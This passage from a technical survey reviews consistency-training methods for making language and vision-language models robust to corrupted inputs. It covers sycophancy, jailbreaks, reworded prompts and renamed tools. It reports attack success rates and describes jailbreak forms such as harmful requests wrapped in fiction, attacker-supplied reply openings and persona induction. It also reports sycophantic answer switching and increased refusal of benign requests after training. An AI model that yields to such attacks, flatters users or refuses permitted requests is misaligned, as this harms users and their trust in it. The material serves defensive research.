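All of NOPD's reported tests use clean pictures, so they don't measure whether the trained models answer better than the originals when a picture is noisy, dark or low in resolution. Li, Liang and colleagues also test on standard benchmarks without adding corruptions. Both studies show that training on corrupted pictures can improve a model on clean ones. It probably improves performance on corrupted pictures too, since the loss targets that directly, but neither paper shows this. Running the original and trained models on corrupted versions of the Geometry3K test diagrams would test it with little compute.

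#### Shorter answers

Training also shortened the answers. On MathVista, Qwen3.5-2B used 57.9% fewer tokens while its accuracy rose by 4.3 points. The method was not designed to shorten answers, and the paper presents the reduction as a gain in efficiency.

Baumann, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers*, trained a model to match a copy of itself that had seen the correct solution. As in the self-distillation experiments described earlier, the rewards discouraged expressions of doubt. Answers became shorter, and accuracy rose on the training problems but stayed flat on the test problems.

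NOPD's teacher is given a clearer picture than the student, though not a solution. A student with a blurred diagram has reason to write that a label might be a 3 or an 8, but the teacher's rewards would discourage that hesitation. The student could then learn not to express doubt about other pictures, even when it is justified. NOPD's accuracy also rose on unfamiliar test sets, so any such harm didn't show up on clean pictures. It would be most likely to appear on corrupted pictures, which the paper didn't test.

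### What the student learns from its own errors

On-policy training has a weakness that training a classifier doesn't have. The teacher has the clean input, but it scores each token as a continuation of what the student has already written. Suppose the student misreads a blurred fox and begins, "The animal is a dog. It has". The teacher's picture shows a fox, so it gives "dog" a lower probability than the student does, and the reward for that word is negative. After that, if the teacher follows the text, it will rate a description of a dog as likely, and the rewards will support the wrong answer. If the misreading comes at token 20 of a 200-token answer, this could affect the 180 scores that come after it.

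*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured how often teachers follow the text in this way by having them continue students' incorrect attempts. Up to half of the failed continuations ended in the student's own wrong answer. *OPD-Aha* (2026) reports the same problem in vision-language models, where a student's erroneous text can overwhelm what the teacher gets from the picture. This matters for NOPD because the clean picture is its teacher's only advantage.

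*Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) measured the effect in agents whose earlier steps contained unresolved errors. In the experiments with Qwen3-8B, 80.2% of the teacher's next actions were appropriate when it wrote the whole action, but only 56.2% were when it had to continue from the student's reasoning and half of the student's action. The study also found that the student's mistakes were useful because they gave the teacher many more chances to show how to recover. Unresolved errors appeared in more than 80% of the exercises that started from the student's history, compared with fewer than 20% of those that started from the teacher's.

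A larger teacher doesn't necessarily help. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) compared token rewards with the correctness of the final answer, using a 1.7-billion-parameter student and teachers of up to 235 billion parameters. The rewards often had the wrong sign, and those from larger teachers were less reliable. Larger teachers gave low scores to almost everything the student wrote, right or wrong, apparently because they would have phrased it differently. This should be less of a problem when the teacher is a frozen copy of the student, since the two start with the same style.

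Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, studied training on text dominated by errors. They selected 904 mathematics problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved at most 75% of the time and trained it on its own attempts, with a frozen four-billion-parameter teacher. The KL divergence fell throughout, but accuracy on a 30-problem competition fell by 6.7 and 20.0 percentage points in two runs and did not change in a third. All eight training configurations they counted lowered accuracy. With the same program, a weaker model trained on easier problems improved from 43.6% to 48.2%.

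The eight-out-of-eight result is weaker evidence than it appears. One of those configurations had no teacher, and another imitated reference solutions instead of scoring the student's text. The untrained model's score varied between 40.0% and 46.7% when Yang, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test, so a baseline that scored high by chance could make several configurations look harmful at once. The successful comparison changed both the model and the difficulty. Still, the loss clearly could fall without the answers improving.

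This is another reason to keep the corruption mild, so that the student's text is mostly right. It may also help to score only the start of each answer, before errors have built up. In NOPD, limiting training answers to 1,024 tokens still gave 79.4% on MathVista, and raising the limit from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens increased the score only from 80.4% to 80.5%.

Other remedies change the text or the target. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation*, the teacher points out the errors in a failed attempt, and the student rewrites the attempt from the last error. This requires a reference answer, which isn't available when training without labels. *OPD-Aha* contrasts the teacher's predictions to isolate the picture's influence, then lowers the target probability of continuations that don't fit the picture. Its student learned to break off a flawed line of reasoning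 and, a little later, to rely on the picture again.

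## Prompts with misleading or hostile text

A language model may answer a question correctly and then switch to a wrong answer because the user mentions a different opinion. It may also refuse a harmful request and then comply when the same request appears inside a piece of fiction or a long list of harmless requests. Researchers call the first failure sycophancy and the second a jailbreak. In both cases the model already responds well to the clean prompt, and the corruption is text added to that prompt.

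Added text leaves the original question intact, unlike blur or noise. The student usually has all the information the teacher had, so it can match the teacher if it learns which part of the prompt to ignore.

### Training on the clean answer

*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees et al., 2024) introduced the simplest version, bias-augmented consistency training. A model first answers a multiple-choice question, often with its reasoning written out, and a program stores the answer. The program then adds a remark to the prompt in which the user suggests one of the options. Finally, the model trains to give the stored answer to the altered prompt. All stored answers come from the starting weights, so the teacher is frozen even though no second network runs during training.

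The program picks the suggested option at random, so the suggestion is sometimes correct. If it were always wrong, the student could lower its loss by avoiding whatever the user suggests, which would replace one bias with another.

#### Why sampled answers give forward KL

The loss on a stored answer is its negative log-probability under the student. Let $p(y)$ be the teacher's probability of writing the whole answer $y$ after the clean prompt, and $q(y)$ the student's probability of writing it after the altered one. Averaged over answers that the teacher writes, the loss is

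$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[-\log q(y)\big] = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y) + \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

$H(p)$ is constant, as it is for a single distribution, so minimising this cross-entropy minimises the forward KL between the distributions over whole answers. The engineer needs to store only the text of each answer, not a distribution over the whole vocabulary for every token.

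Sampling the teacher's answer makes the updates noisier. For the fox picture, where the teacher gives "fox" a probability of 0.70 and the student gives it 0.10, the gradient on the fox logit is −0.90 when the sampled answer is "fox" and +0.10 otherwise. The average is $0.70 \times (-0.90) + 0.30 \times 0.10 = -0.60$, the same as the forward gradient calculated earlier.

This equality requires sampling from the teacher's unadjusted probabilities (temperature 1), as Chua and colleagues did. Lower temperatures make the target more confident than the teacher, and always taking the most likely answer turns the target into an ordinary label. The equality also holds less well when training repeats a small set of stored answers many times, because the student can memorise one answer per prompt.

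The loss they actually used also trained the student to predict the altered prompts, because OpenAI's training service did not let them exclude the prompt from it.

#### How far the training transferred

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 10,000 altered prompts, half with written reasoning and half with only an answer. To preserve other abilities, they added 10,000 ordinary instructions that the same model had answered. They also trained a control model on its own answers to clean prompts, to separate the effect of the altered prompts from that of further training.

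They tested the models with nine kinds of misleading prompt, on question sets absent from training. For most kinds of prompt, the score is how much more often the model picks a particular wrong answer when the prompt favours it than when it doesn't. For "Are you sure?" and swapped options, the score is how often the model changes its answer. Scores are percentages, and those for the two trained models are averaged over eight training runs.

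| What misleads the model | Original | Control | Trained on altered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| The same question appears earlier with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| A symbol marks the right answers in the examples, then a wrong one | 52 | 34 | 21 |
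| Examples in which a bet's outcome matches its merit | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| A wrong answer in the model's own earlier turn | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| An argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Two options in swapped order | 51 | 48 | 49 |

The effect of a user's suggestion fell by 86%. Across the eight kinds not used in training, the average fell from 43% to 27%, a relative drop of 37%. The control model's average was 38%, so some of that improvement came from further training alone.

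The student also recovered most of the accuracy lost to the suggestions. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the original model was right 48.0% of the time and the student 59.0%. The student approached the original model's 61.7% accuracy on clean prompts but did not exceed it, as expected from the earlier analysis of frozen teachers.

Training on varied remarks helped. With 64 paraphrases of the suggestion, which Chua and colleagues generated with GPT-4, the average reduction on other kinds of misleading text was 37%, compared with 20% for a single version. But even after the varied training, the model's answers were as inconsistent as before, or slightly more so, when GPT-4 reworded the questions without changing their meaning. The order of the options is a more basic problem, because every prompt has to list them in some order, so no clean version exists.

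The training also improved the reasoning that the model writes before its answer, without requiring anyone to judge which reasoning was correct. Models usually justify a suggested answer without mentioning the suggestion, and sometimes the justification is coherent enough to fool a reader. Chua and colleagues rated the reasoning on one set of questions by hand, without knowing which model had written it. Coherent arguments for the answer that the prompt favoured made up 27.2% of the original model's responses, 21.9% of the control's and 15.1% of the trained model's.

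General instruction-following did not get worse, but accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistake. A student that learns to ignore a user's remarks can also ignore remarks it needs for the task.

### Matching activations at the end of the prompt

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares answer matching with activation consistency training, which tries to match activations inside the network. These activations are the transformer's residual stream, a vector for each token to which every layer adds its results. The method is the language-model counterpart of matching image features.

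Before any training, they tested the idea by recording Gemma 2 2B's activations on a clean question and copying them into the same model while it processed the same question with a user's wrong suggestion added. This activation patching raised the share of questions on which the model avoided the suggested answer from 49% to 86%. Patching a single layer raised it to only 65%, so the training covers all layers.

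The 86% score is probably close to the best possible. Gemma 2 2B answers 61% of the clean questions correctly, and if its errors are spread evenly across the three wrong options, it would pick the suggested one by chance about 13% of the time.

The training loss is

$$L_{\text{act}} = \frac{1}{M\,|E|}\sum_{l=1}^{M}\sum_{t\in E}\Big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(x') - \mathrm{sg}\big[h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x)\big]\Big\|^2$$

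Here $x$ is the clean prompt and $x'$ is the altered one. The vector $h_{\theta,t,l}$ is the activation at token $t$ after layer $l$ of $M$ with weights $\theta$. The teacher keeps the starting weights $\theta_0$, so the stop-gradient sg is redundant. The shared ending $E$ is the longest run of tokens that both prompts end with.

Suppose the clean prompt is "Which animal digs a den? (A) fox (B) trout", and the altered prompt puts "I think it's B." in front. The added words have no counterpart in the clean prompt, so they can't be matched. The question is the same in both prompts, but its activations differ because each token's activations depend on everything before it. By matching the frozen copy's activations on the question, the student learns to process it as if the remark were absent.

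Irpan and colleagues first tried matching at all positions, but training became unstable. Matching only the shared ending has a drawback when the hostile wording comes last, because that ending may then be only the marker that closes the prompt.

Even a loss of zero would not guarantee the same answer, because the student can still attend to the added remark while generating its answer. Irpan and colleagues mention this as a possible cause of the remaining 14% in the patching test. Their main text describes patching every prompt position, but a figure caption limits the patching to the shared ending. If the main text is right, patching hid more of the suggestion than the training could. The trained Gemma 2 2B avoided the suggested answer 64% of the time, an improvement less than half as large as the one from patching.

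### Results on sycophancy

The comparison included two other methods. Direct preference optimisation trains a model to raise the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. Here the preferred answer came from the clean prompt and the rejected one from the altered prompt. The older-data baseline trained the model on answers from an earlier model, GPT-3.5-Turbo. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, and its accuracy on the same questions without suggestions.

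| Training | Gemma 3 27B, avoided | Gemma 3 27B, clean accuracy | Gemini 2.5 Flash, avoided | Gemini 2.5 Flash, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 81.4 | 86.0 | 90.3 |
| Older model's answers | 73.0 | 79.7 | 81.4 | 66.4 |
| Preference optimisation | 72.5 | 82.9 | 73.0 | 89.6 |
| Activation matching | 80.1 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 87.8 |
| Answer matching | 79.5 | 82.3 | 89.2 | 89.1 |

The two consistency methods performed similarly on Gemma. On Gemini, which started with less sycophancy, answer matching helped a little and activation matching barely helped. Training on the older answers reduced Gemini's clean accuracy by 24 points, which is a strong reason to generate targets with the model's own weights, at least when the alternative is a much weaker model.

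These scores may include some of the new bias that Chua and colleagues tried to avoid. Irpan and colleagues describe their training prompts as suggesting an incorrect answer, but also say they used the earlier dataset, where suggestions were random. If the suggestions were always wrong, a student could have learned to avoid the suggested option. This would raise its test score, because the test's suggestions were always wrong too.

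### Jailbreaks and refused benign requests

For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues wrapped each harmful request in several kinds of hostile wording and kept only cases where the model refused the clean request but complied with the altered one. This left 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on the model. The filter removes cases where the teacher's answer to the clean request is harmful, which would teach the student to comply consistently.

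They then measured attack success, the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with, on two test sets, ClearHarm and WildguardTest. On two others, XSTest and WildJailbreak, they measured the percentage of benign but harmful-looking requests the model answered. The results below are for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The older-data baseline used refusals written by Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Training | ClearHarm, attack success | WildguardTest, attack success | XSTest, answered | WildJailbreak, answered |
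|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| Older model's answers | 11.2 | 13.9 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Preference optimisation | 3.5 | 8.1 | 83.7 | 63.8 |
| Activation matching | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| Answer matching | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |

Averaged over each pair of test sets, the model trained with answer matching had an attack success rate of 5.7% and answered 75.5% of benign requests. With activation matching, the figures were 38.1% and 88.3%. The untrained model's were 57.5% and 93.8%, so answer matching stopped most attacks but lowered the share of benign requests answered by about 18 points.

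The filter probably contributes to this problem. Every target in the filtered data is a refusal, so a student that refuses everything would already have a fairly low loss. The frozen teacher does little to prevent this, because its answers here vary only in wording. The filter also changes the distribution the student learns. If the teacher refuses a borderline request 80% of the time and the filter keeps only the refusals, the student learns to refuse it every time.

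Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests with helpful answers to the training data would reduce the problem, but they left such examples out to compare the methods in isolation. Another option would be to wrap harmless requests in the same hostile wording, because the student's response would then have to depend on the request itself to match the teacher's.

The size of the loss on benign requests is uncertain. The benign test sets contain only 86 and 105 requests, all chosen because they resemble harmful ones, so the loss on everyday requests could be much smaller. Another copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the responses. On a sample of difficult cases, the researchers agreed with 91% of its judgements of harmful answers but only 79% of its judgements of benign refusals.

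The figures also show only one point on each method's trade-off between safety and helpfulness. Irpan and colleagues chose the learning rate that best balanced the two on separate data, and some other settings for answer matching gave less protection but fewer refusals. Training on the older model's refusals looks competitive on this trade-off, with average attack success of about 13% and 85% of benign requests answered. Freshly generated targets therefore had no clear advantage here, unlike in the sycophancy test. The older model was only one generation behind this time, which may explain the difference.

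Activation matching did better on some other models. On Gemma 2 27B, it cut attack success on ClearHarm from 71.3% to 13.5% without reducing the share of benign requests answered. On Gemma 3 4B, it cut attack success only from 88.8% to 72.4%. Answer matching cut it to 3.5% on Gemma 2 27B and 33.7% on Gemma 3 4B.

In a summary of the work, Irpan and colleagues recommend answer matching overall. It doesn't require access to activations, and if a developer changes how the model should respond to clean prompts, newly generated targets include the change.

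#### Different changes to the model

Irpan and colleagues tested whether the two methods reach the same solution by tracking both losses while training Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy. Answer matching moved the activations on the two prompts further apart, while activation matching hardly reduced the loss on the stored answers. A model can therefore learn to resist a suggestion without processing the question as it would on a clean prompt.

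When given hostile prompts, Gemini tended to refuse directly after answer matching, but after activation matching it more often explained its refusal or stayed in the requested role without giving the harmful information.

When Gemini was trained with both losses, 6.6% of attacks succeeded and the model answered 75.7% of benign requests, almost the same as with answer matching alone. This is a weak test of the combination, because the activation loss had a weight of only 0.0001 and the answer-matching loss may have overwhelmed it.

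### Attention weights and MLP activations

A transformer layer has two main parts. Attention gathers information from other tokens, and a small network called an MLP then processes each token separately. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, added a matching method for each part. With $S$ for the student and $T$ for the teacher, the losses are

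$$L_{\text{att}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{l,h,t}\;\mathrm{JS}\big(A^S_{l,h,t},\,A^T_{l,h,t}\big) \qquad L_{\text{MLP}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{l,t}\left(1 - \frac{m^S_{l,t}\cdot m^T_{l,t}}{\|m^S_{l,t}\|\,\|m^T_{l,t}\|}\right)$$

$A_{l,h,t}$ is the distribution of attention that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to other tokens when it processes token $t$, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The vector $m_{l,t}$ contains the MLP's internal activations. The MLP loss depends only on the angle between the activation vectors from the clean and altered prompts. Both losses cover only tokens that the two prompts share.

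Gautam and colleagues kept a frozen teacher without having to hold a second full model in memory. They left the original weights unchanged and trained a small set of added weights, known as a LoRA adapter. Switching the adapter off turns the student back into the teacher.

#### Sycophancy and jailbreaks again

In five models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, matching internal values almost eliminated the effect of a user's suggestion. Matching residual-stream activations left 3% of the original effect, compared with 8.5% for attention, 10% for MLP activations and 95% for answers.

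This poor result for answer matching conflicts with the earlier experiments by Irpan and colleagues, in which the method raised the share of wrong suggestions that Gemma 3 4B avoided from 62% to 74%. Gautam and colleagues found no improvement in the same model, but they trained small adapters for one pass over 4,000 prompts, which may have been too little for this loss. Their results therefore don't show that answers are a worse target than internal values.

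The choice of loss also had a large effect. For MLP matching on Gemma 3 4B, the angle-based loss left 13% of the original effect, while the squared distance between vectors rescaled to length one left 67%. Gautam and colleagues attribute the difference to the rescaling, which they say discards useful information about length. But the angle-based loss discards the same information, since the squared distance is exactly twice that loss. The gap more likely comes from the numerical scale of the loss or another implementation detail.

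The near-elimination of sycophancy also did not occur on every test. On a set of questions in which users describe their own views, sycophantic answers fell only from 90% to between 78% and 84%. A model with no sycophancy would score 50%.

Only attention matching clearly lowered the average jailbreak success rate on ClearHarm, from 35% to 27%. The rate was 36% with answer matching and 37% with MLP matching. The paper lists a score for residual-stream matching in one table but states elsewhere that this test was not run. Attention matching cut the success rate on Gemma 3 4B from 51% to 23% but raised it from 6% to 27% on Qwen3-4B, which had refused almost everything before. Gautam and colleagues did not test whether the trained models refused benign requests more often.

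#### Longer and stranger contexts

The study's main contribution is four settings beyond the usual wrong suggestions and hostile wording. The table covers the three in which Gautam and colleagues compared different targets. Lower percentages are better in all three.

| Added text and what the score measures | No training | Answers | Residual stream | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about a harmful figure: model adopts that identity | 93 | 0 | 39 | 49 | 0 |
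| Supplied opening of the model's reply: extra compliance, Llama 3.1 8B | 52 | 0 | 50 | 46 | – |
| Twenty rejections of its answers to puzzles: final reply reads as distressed | 89 | 0 | 87 | 91 | 95 |

Answer matching won or tied in all three settings. In the first, the prompt contains harmless-looking biographical facts that together point to a particular person, and the model may start to answer as that person. Answer matching on facts about one dictator stopped this for all 44 figures tested, including the benign ones. MLP matching also stopped it, but the average score for acceptable answers fell from 90 to 60 out of 100 when the facts described a benign figure. The score was exactly 60 for each of the 20 benign figures, which suggests a fixed reply or a problem with the scoring.

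In the second setting, an attacker supplies the first words of the model's reply, and the model continues from there. This text comes after the prompt, so it can't affect the activations or attention at any prompt token. The internal losses are therefore zero from the start and provide no training signal. This makes it hard to explain the study's finding that residual-stream matching raised extra compliance on Gemma 3 27B from 36% to 80%.

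Gautam and colleagues applied answer matching inside the supplied text. At each position, they trained the student to match the teacher's distribution for the first token of a normal reply, so that the student could break off and refuse. They also added a small supervised loss on example refusals, so the fall to zero doesn't come from the consistency loss alone.

In the third setting, a user rejects every answer for 20 turns, and the model's replies begin to resemble emotional distress. The clean prompt contains only the original task, so most of the conversation has no clean counterpart. This isn't a problem for answer matching, because the target is the teacher's calm reply to the original task. Another model rewrote some of these replies to fit the tone.

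The fourth setting starts with models that Gautam and colleagues had fine-tuned on harmful advice, under an instruction describing the bad behaviour. The models behaved well without the instruction, but they gave harmful answers 29% to 40% of the time when it was restored. Training each model on about 200 of its own answers, generated without the instruction, brought this close to zero and also worked for most rewordings of the instruction. The method depends on those answers being good, and a misaligned starting model may not produce good ones.

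Training for one setting can affect another, but the evidence is unreliable. After answer matching against distress, Gemma 3 27B's score on ClearHarm rose from 0.49 to 0.87. In one of the paper's tables, these numbers are the rate of successful attacks, which would mean the model became far less safe. In another, they are the share of harmful requests refused, which would mean it became far safer. Even if the second table is right, the model might be refusing more requests of all kinds, including benign ones.

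## Whether the consistency loss adds anything to varied training data

A student trained on corrupted inputs might improve only because it has seen more varied data. If so, the consistency loss adds nothing, and an engineer could drop it and avoid running the teacher. The AugMix experiments partly support this objection, because most of the improvement there came from the blended images alone.

The objection assumes that the student can also learn from altered inputs in another way, such as from labels or a reward for correct answers. When the method uses a frozen copy and no labels, the teacher's output is the only target, so removing the consistency loss removes the entire training signal. Most of the comparisons below therefore come from training with labels or rewards, on reworded prompts and renamed tools.

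### What the loss adds to a label

Suppose the student trains on both the label and a forward consistency loss with weight $\lambda$, computed on the same corrupted input. Let $y_k$ be 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The labelled loss has the gradient $q_k - y_k$ on each logit, and with the target held constant, the two gradients add up to

$$(q_k - y_k) + \lambda(q_k - p_k) = (1+\lambda)\left[q_k - \frac{y_k + \lambda p_k}{1+\lambda}\right]$$

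Together, the two losses act like one labelled loss with a softer label, a weighted average of the true label and the teacher's output. For the fox picture with $\lambda = 1$, the softer label is (0.85, 0.145, 0.005). If the teacher is almost certain of the right answer, the softer label hardly differs from the true one, and the consistency loss only gives corrupted inputs more weight. It adds more when the teacher's probabilities for the other classes contain useful information.

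A consistency loss can add more when the model is trained with reinforcement learning. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes a group of answers to each question, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. If all the answers to a question get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the rewards. A consistency loss can still train the model on that question, because it compares the model's predictions with the frozen copy's at every token.

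### Reworded prompts and a reward

In *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two vision-language models with GRPO on exam questions, medical images and documents, using a program to check the answers. When every training question used the same prompt template, the models did well on that template and worse on others. On reworded prompts, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 49.2% across seven test sets after this training, down from 49.9% before it.

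Their method, PIRL, trains on five templates and makes three further changes:

- *A graded reward.* A right answer in the requested format earns 1, a wrong answer in that format earns 0, and a missing or badly formatted answer earns −1. A small bonus depends on the answer's meaning.
- *An adversary.* A search looks for a small change to the vectors that represent the instruction inside the model, chosen to lower the reward. The picture and the question stay the same.
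- *A consistency loss.* At each token, the loss is $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}[p])$, where $q$ is the prediction with the altered instruction and $p$ the prediction with the clean one.

This is reverse KL with a synchronised teacher, because both predictions come from the current weights. The table shows average accuracy over the seven test sets, in per cent, and how many percentage points it changed when the prompts were reworded.

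| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, usual prompt | Change when reworded | Qwen3-VL-8B, usual prompt | Change when reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9 | 0.0 | 55.4 | +0.3 |
| GRPO, one template | 52.2 | −2.9 | 57.5 | −1.3 |
| GRPO, five templates | 51.5 | −1.1 | 57.0 | −0.9 |
| PIRL | 52.8 | −0.1 | 58.4 | −0.5 |

Training on five templates alone removed more than half of the drop on the older model and a little under a third on the newer one. PIRL did better on average, but on GMAI, a medical test set not used in training, it lost 2.7 points on both models, compared with 1.3 for five-template training.

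These figures can't show what the consistency loss contributed, because PIRL also changed the reward. Better rewards for formatting could explain much of the gain by themselves, since a new template often asks for the answer in a new format. Tang and colleagues removed components one at a time on the three exam test sets, using the older model:

| Components | Change when reworded |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | −2.3 |
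| Graded reward and adversary, one template | −0.9 |
| Graded reward and five templates, no adversary | 0.0 |
| All three | +0.6 |

They treat differences of up to 1.5 points as inconclusive, which includes the adversary's extra 0.6 points. They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show that the adversary or the graded reward is necessary beyond the templates, and describe both as additions that did no detectable harm. The consistency loss isn't listed as a separate component. It was presumably used only with the adversary, since without an altered instruction there is nothing to compare. Five-template GRPO with none of the additions lost 0.6 points on the same three test sets, so all the additions together gained only 1.2 points over the templates alone.

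A harsher test also altered the questions and pictures. PIRL lost less accuracy on average than five-template training, by 0.6 points on the older model and 0.8 on the newer one. But some of these alterations changed the task. On MathVista, where multiple-choice questions became open-ended ones, every method lost between 47 and 49 points.

### Reworded prompts and labels

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, compared a consistency method called PPCL with simpler ways of arranging the same kind of varied data. They trained four models, Llama3.2-1B, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B, on 48 labelled data sets. They then tested them on 11 data sets from kinds of task absent from training. Each data set came with several prompt templates written by people. Four strategies used only the ordinary labelled loss:

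- *Single.* Each data set uses one template throughout.
- *All shuffled.* Examples and templates go into batches at random.
- *All in one batch.* Each example appears in the same batch under all its templates.
- *One at a time.* Each batch uses only one template.

PPCL adds a Jensen–Shannon term to the labelled loss. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis with the same models and data sets, gives the exact form. For each template $l$, it averages the model's predicted distributions over the $T$ tokens of the correct answer,

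$$\bar p_l = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(\cdot\mid x_l,\,y_{<t})$$

and the loss is the average of $\mathrm{JS}(\bar p_l, \bar p_{l'})$ over all pairs of templates. Here $x_l$ is the example written with template $l$, and $y_{<t}$ is the correct answer up to token $t$. Averaging over tokens discards their order, so two templates could give the same average while disagreeing at each position. Most answers in the test data are short, which limits the problem.

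This method has no teacher. No template serves as the clean one, and the formula contains no stop-gradient, so each prediction can move towards the others. Only the labels keep the predictions from converging on a wrong or empty answer.

#### Which strategy won

Multiple templates helped the small models most. Training one template at a time raised the ROUGE-L score (overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1) on the worst test template from 0.210 to 0.363 for Llama3.2-1B and from 0.308 to 0.449 for Qwen3-0.6B. Sadrieh and Štefánik found this strategy the most reliable. On all four models, the best batch strategy matched or beat PPCL on worst-template ROUGE-L. When the model only had to rank the possible answers, PPCL had the best average and worst-template accuracy on Llama3.1-8B.

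The thesis restricted every method to templates that share the same expected answers, which PPCL requires. Among the batch strategies, "all shuffled" now had the largest average gain on three of the four models, and "one at a time" had the largest on Llama3.2-1B. PPCL was again the best method on Llama3.1-8B, this time on every measure. On both Qwen models, PPCL did worse than training on each data set's first template alone.

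The two works disagree about the best way to fill a batch but agree that PPCL is unreliable. Their agreement is not independent confirmation, because they share an author, models and data. Sadrieh and Štefánik tuned the weight of the consistency loss only on the two small models, and they don't rule out that more tuning would help. No method came close to solving the problem, as the gap between the best and worst templates remained at 40% to 57% of performance.

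#### Why agreement during training didn't carry over

Both works measured the divergence that PPCL tries to reduce. On new examples from the training tasks, with familiar templates, every strategy that used several templates already had a divergence two to five times lower than single-template training. Most of the reduction came from the labels, because predictions that approach the same correct answer also approach each other. PPCL lowered the divergence further on the Llama models, but this advantage disappeared on unfamiliar tasks, where PPCL had the highest divergence of the multi-template methods on Llama3.2-1B.

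Sadrieh then checked whether lower divergence was associated with more stable scores when an example's template changed. Across the multi-template methods, the rank correlation between divergence and instability was 0.66 to 0.71 on the training tasks and close to zero on new ones (−0.06 to 0.13). A falling consistency loss on familiar alterations is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust to new ones.

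Comparing PPCL with training on shuffled data also confounds two changes, one to the loss and one to the batches. PPCL has to put all versions of an example in the same batch, and in the thesis that arrangement was the weakest of the multi-template strategies even without the consistency term. The proposed explanation for its weakness is that the templates' gradients conflict. For 57% of Llama3.2-1B's weights, the gradients from at least two templates had opposite signs.

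That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because if five templates pushed each weight up or down at random, at least two would disagree on about 94% of weights. But conflict seems to matter. When Sadrieh combined only the gradients that agreed with the prevailing direction, the variation in each example's score across templates roughly halved on the two small models. The benefit didn't appear on the larger models, where only small added sets of weights were trained.

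A frozen teacher doesn't need this arrangement, because its output for the clean prompt can be stored in advance. The student can then train on one altered version at a time, in any batch. PPCL's results therefore provide little evidence about training with a frozen copy, though they do suggest that agreement on familiar prompts may not extend to unfamiliar tasks.

### Renamed tools

Some alterations change the right output. If a developer renames a language-model agent's weather tool from `forecast` to `function_42`, the correct call uses different tokens. A token-by-token KL would penalise the student for using the new name. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (Tajdini, Kaur and Qi, 2026) solves this by comparing tool choices instead of tokens.

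The CIPR method first creates a clean interface by giving every tool and argument a neutral name, such as `function_01`, while keeping the descriptions. A program then makes an altered version with new names in a new order. It also adds a degraded copy of every tool, for example one whose description marks it as deprecated or slower. Because the program made the changes, it is known which tools correspond across the two versions.

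#### Computing the KL over tool choices

Let $\pi(o)$ be the probability that the model writes the tokens that open a tool call, and $\pi(n_a\mid o)$ the probability that it then writes the name of tool $a$. The probability of each action is

$$P(a) = \pi(o)\,\frac{\pi(n_a\mid o)}{\sum_b \pi(n_b\mid o)}, \qquad P(\varnothing) = 1-\pi(o)$$

where the sum covers the available tools and $\varnothing$ means answering without a call. Suppose the model opens a call with probability 0.9, then names one tool with probability 0.6 and the other with 0.2. Rescaling makes these 0.75 and 0.25, so the three actions have probabilities of 0.675, 0.225 and 0.10. The program can compare this list with the list from the altered interface, tool by tool, whatever the names. The arguments of the call don't enter the comparison.

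CIPR adds two consistency terms to the reward-based loss. The rescoring term takes an answer written under the clean interface, replaces the tool names throughout, and compares the action probabilities wherever the model made a choice. The model doesn't have to generate any new text for this. The rollout term has the model write several answers under each interface and compares the average action probabilities of the two groups, so the reasoning can differ, as it should when new tools appear.

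Both terms use reverse KL with a stop-gradient and a synchronised teacher, which is the current model under the clean interface. Reverse KL is useful here because it is zero-forcing, meaning it pushes the student's probability towards zero wherever the teacher's is zero. A degraded twin doesn't exist in the clean interface, so its teacher probability is zero, and a tiny floor on that probability keeps the loss finite. With a floor of $10^{-12}$, a student probability of 0.1 on a twin adds about 2.5 to the loss. Under forward KL, the twin's own term would be zero.

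#### Gains over the same altered interfaces

Tajdini and colleagues trained two Qwen models on 3,920 examples and tested them on 2,501 requests from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. The test used alterations that didn't appear in training, including typing errors, misleading extra tools, and pairs of equivalent tools in which the cheaper or faster one had a new name and the worse one had the familiar name. The comparison run trained on the same altered interfaces as the full method, but without the consistency terms. Figures are percentages of correct calls.

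| Training, and names seen in testing | Qwen2.5-3B, unaltered | Qwen2.5-3B, new alterations | Qwen3.5-4B, unaltered | Qwen3.5-4B, new alterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original names | 73.3 | 40.6 | 84.8 | 76.4 |
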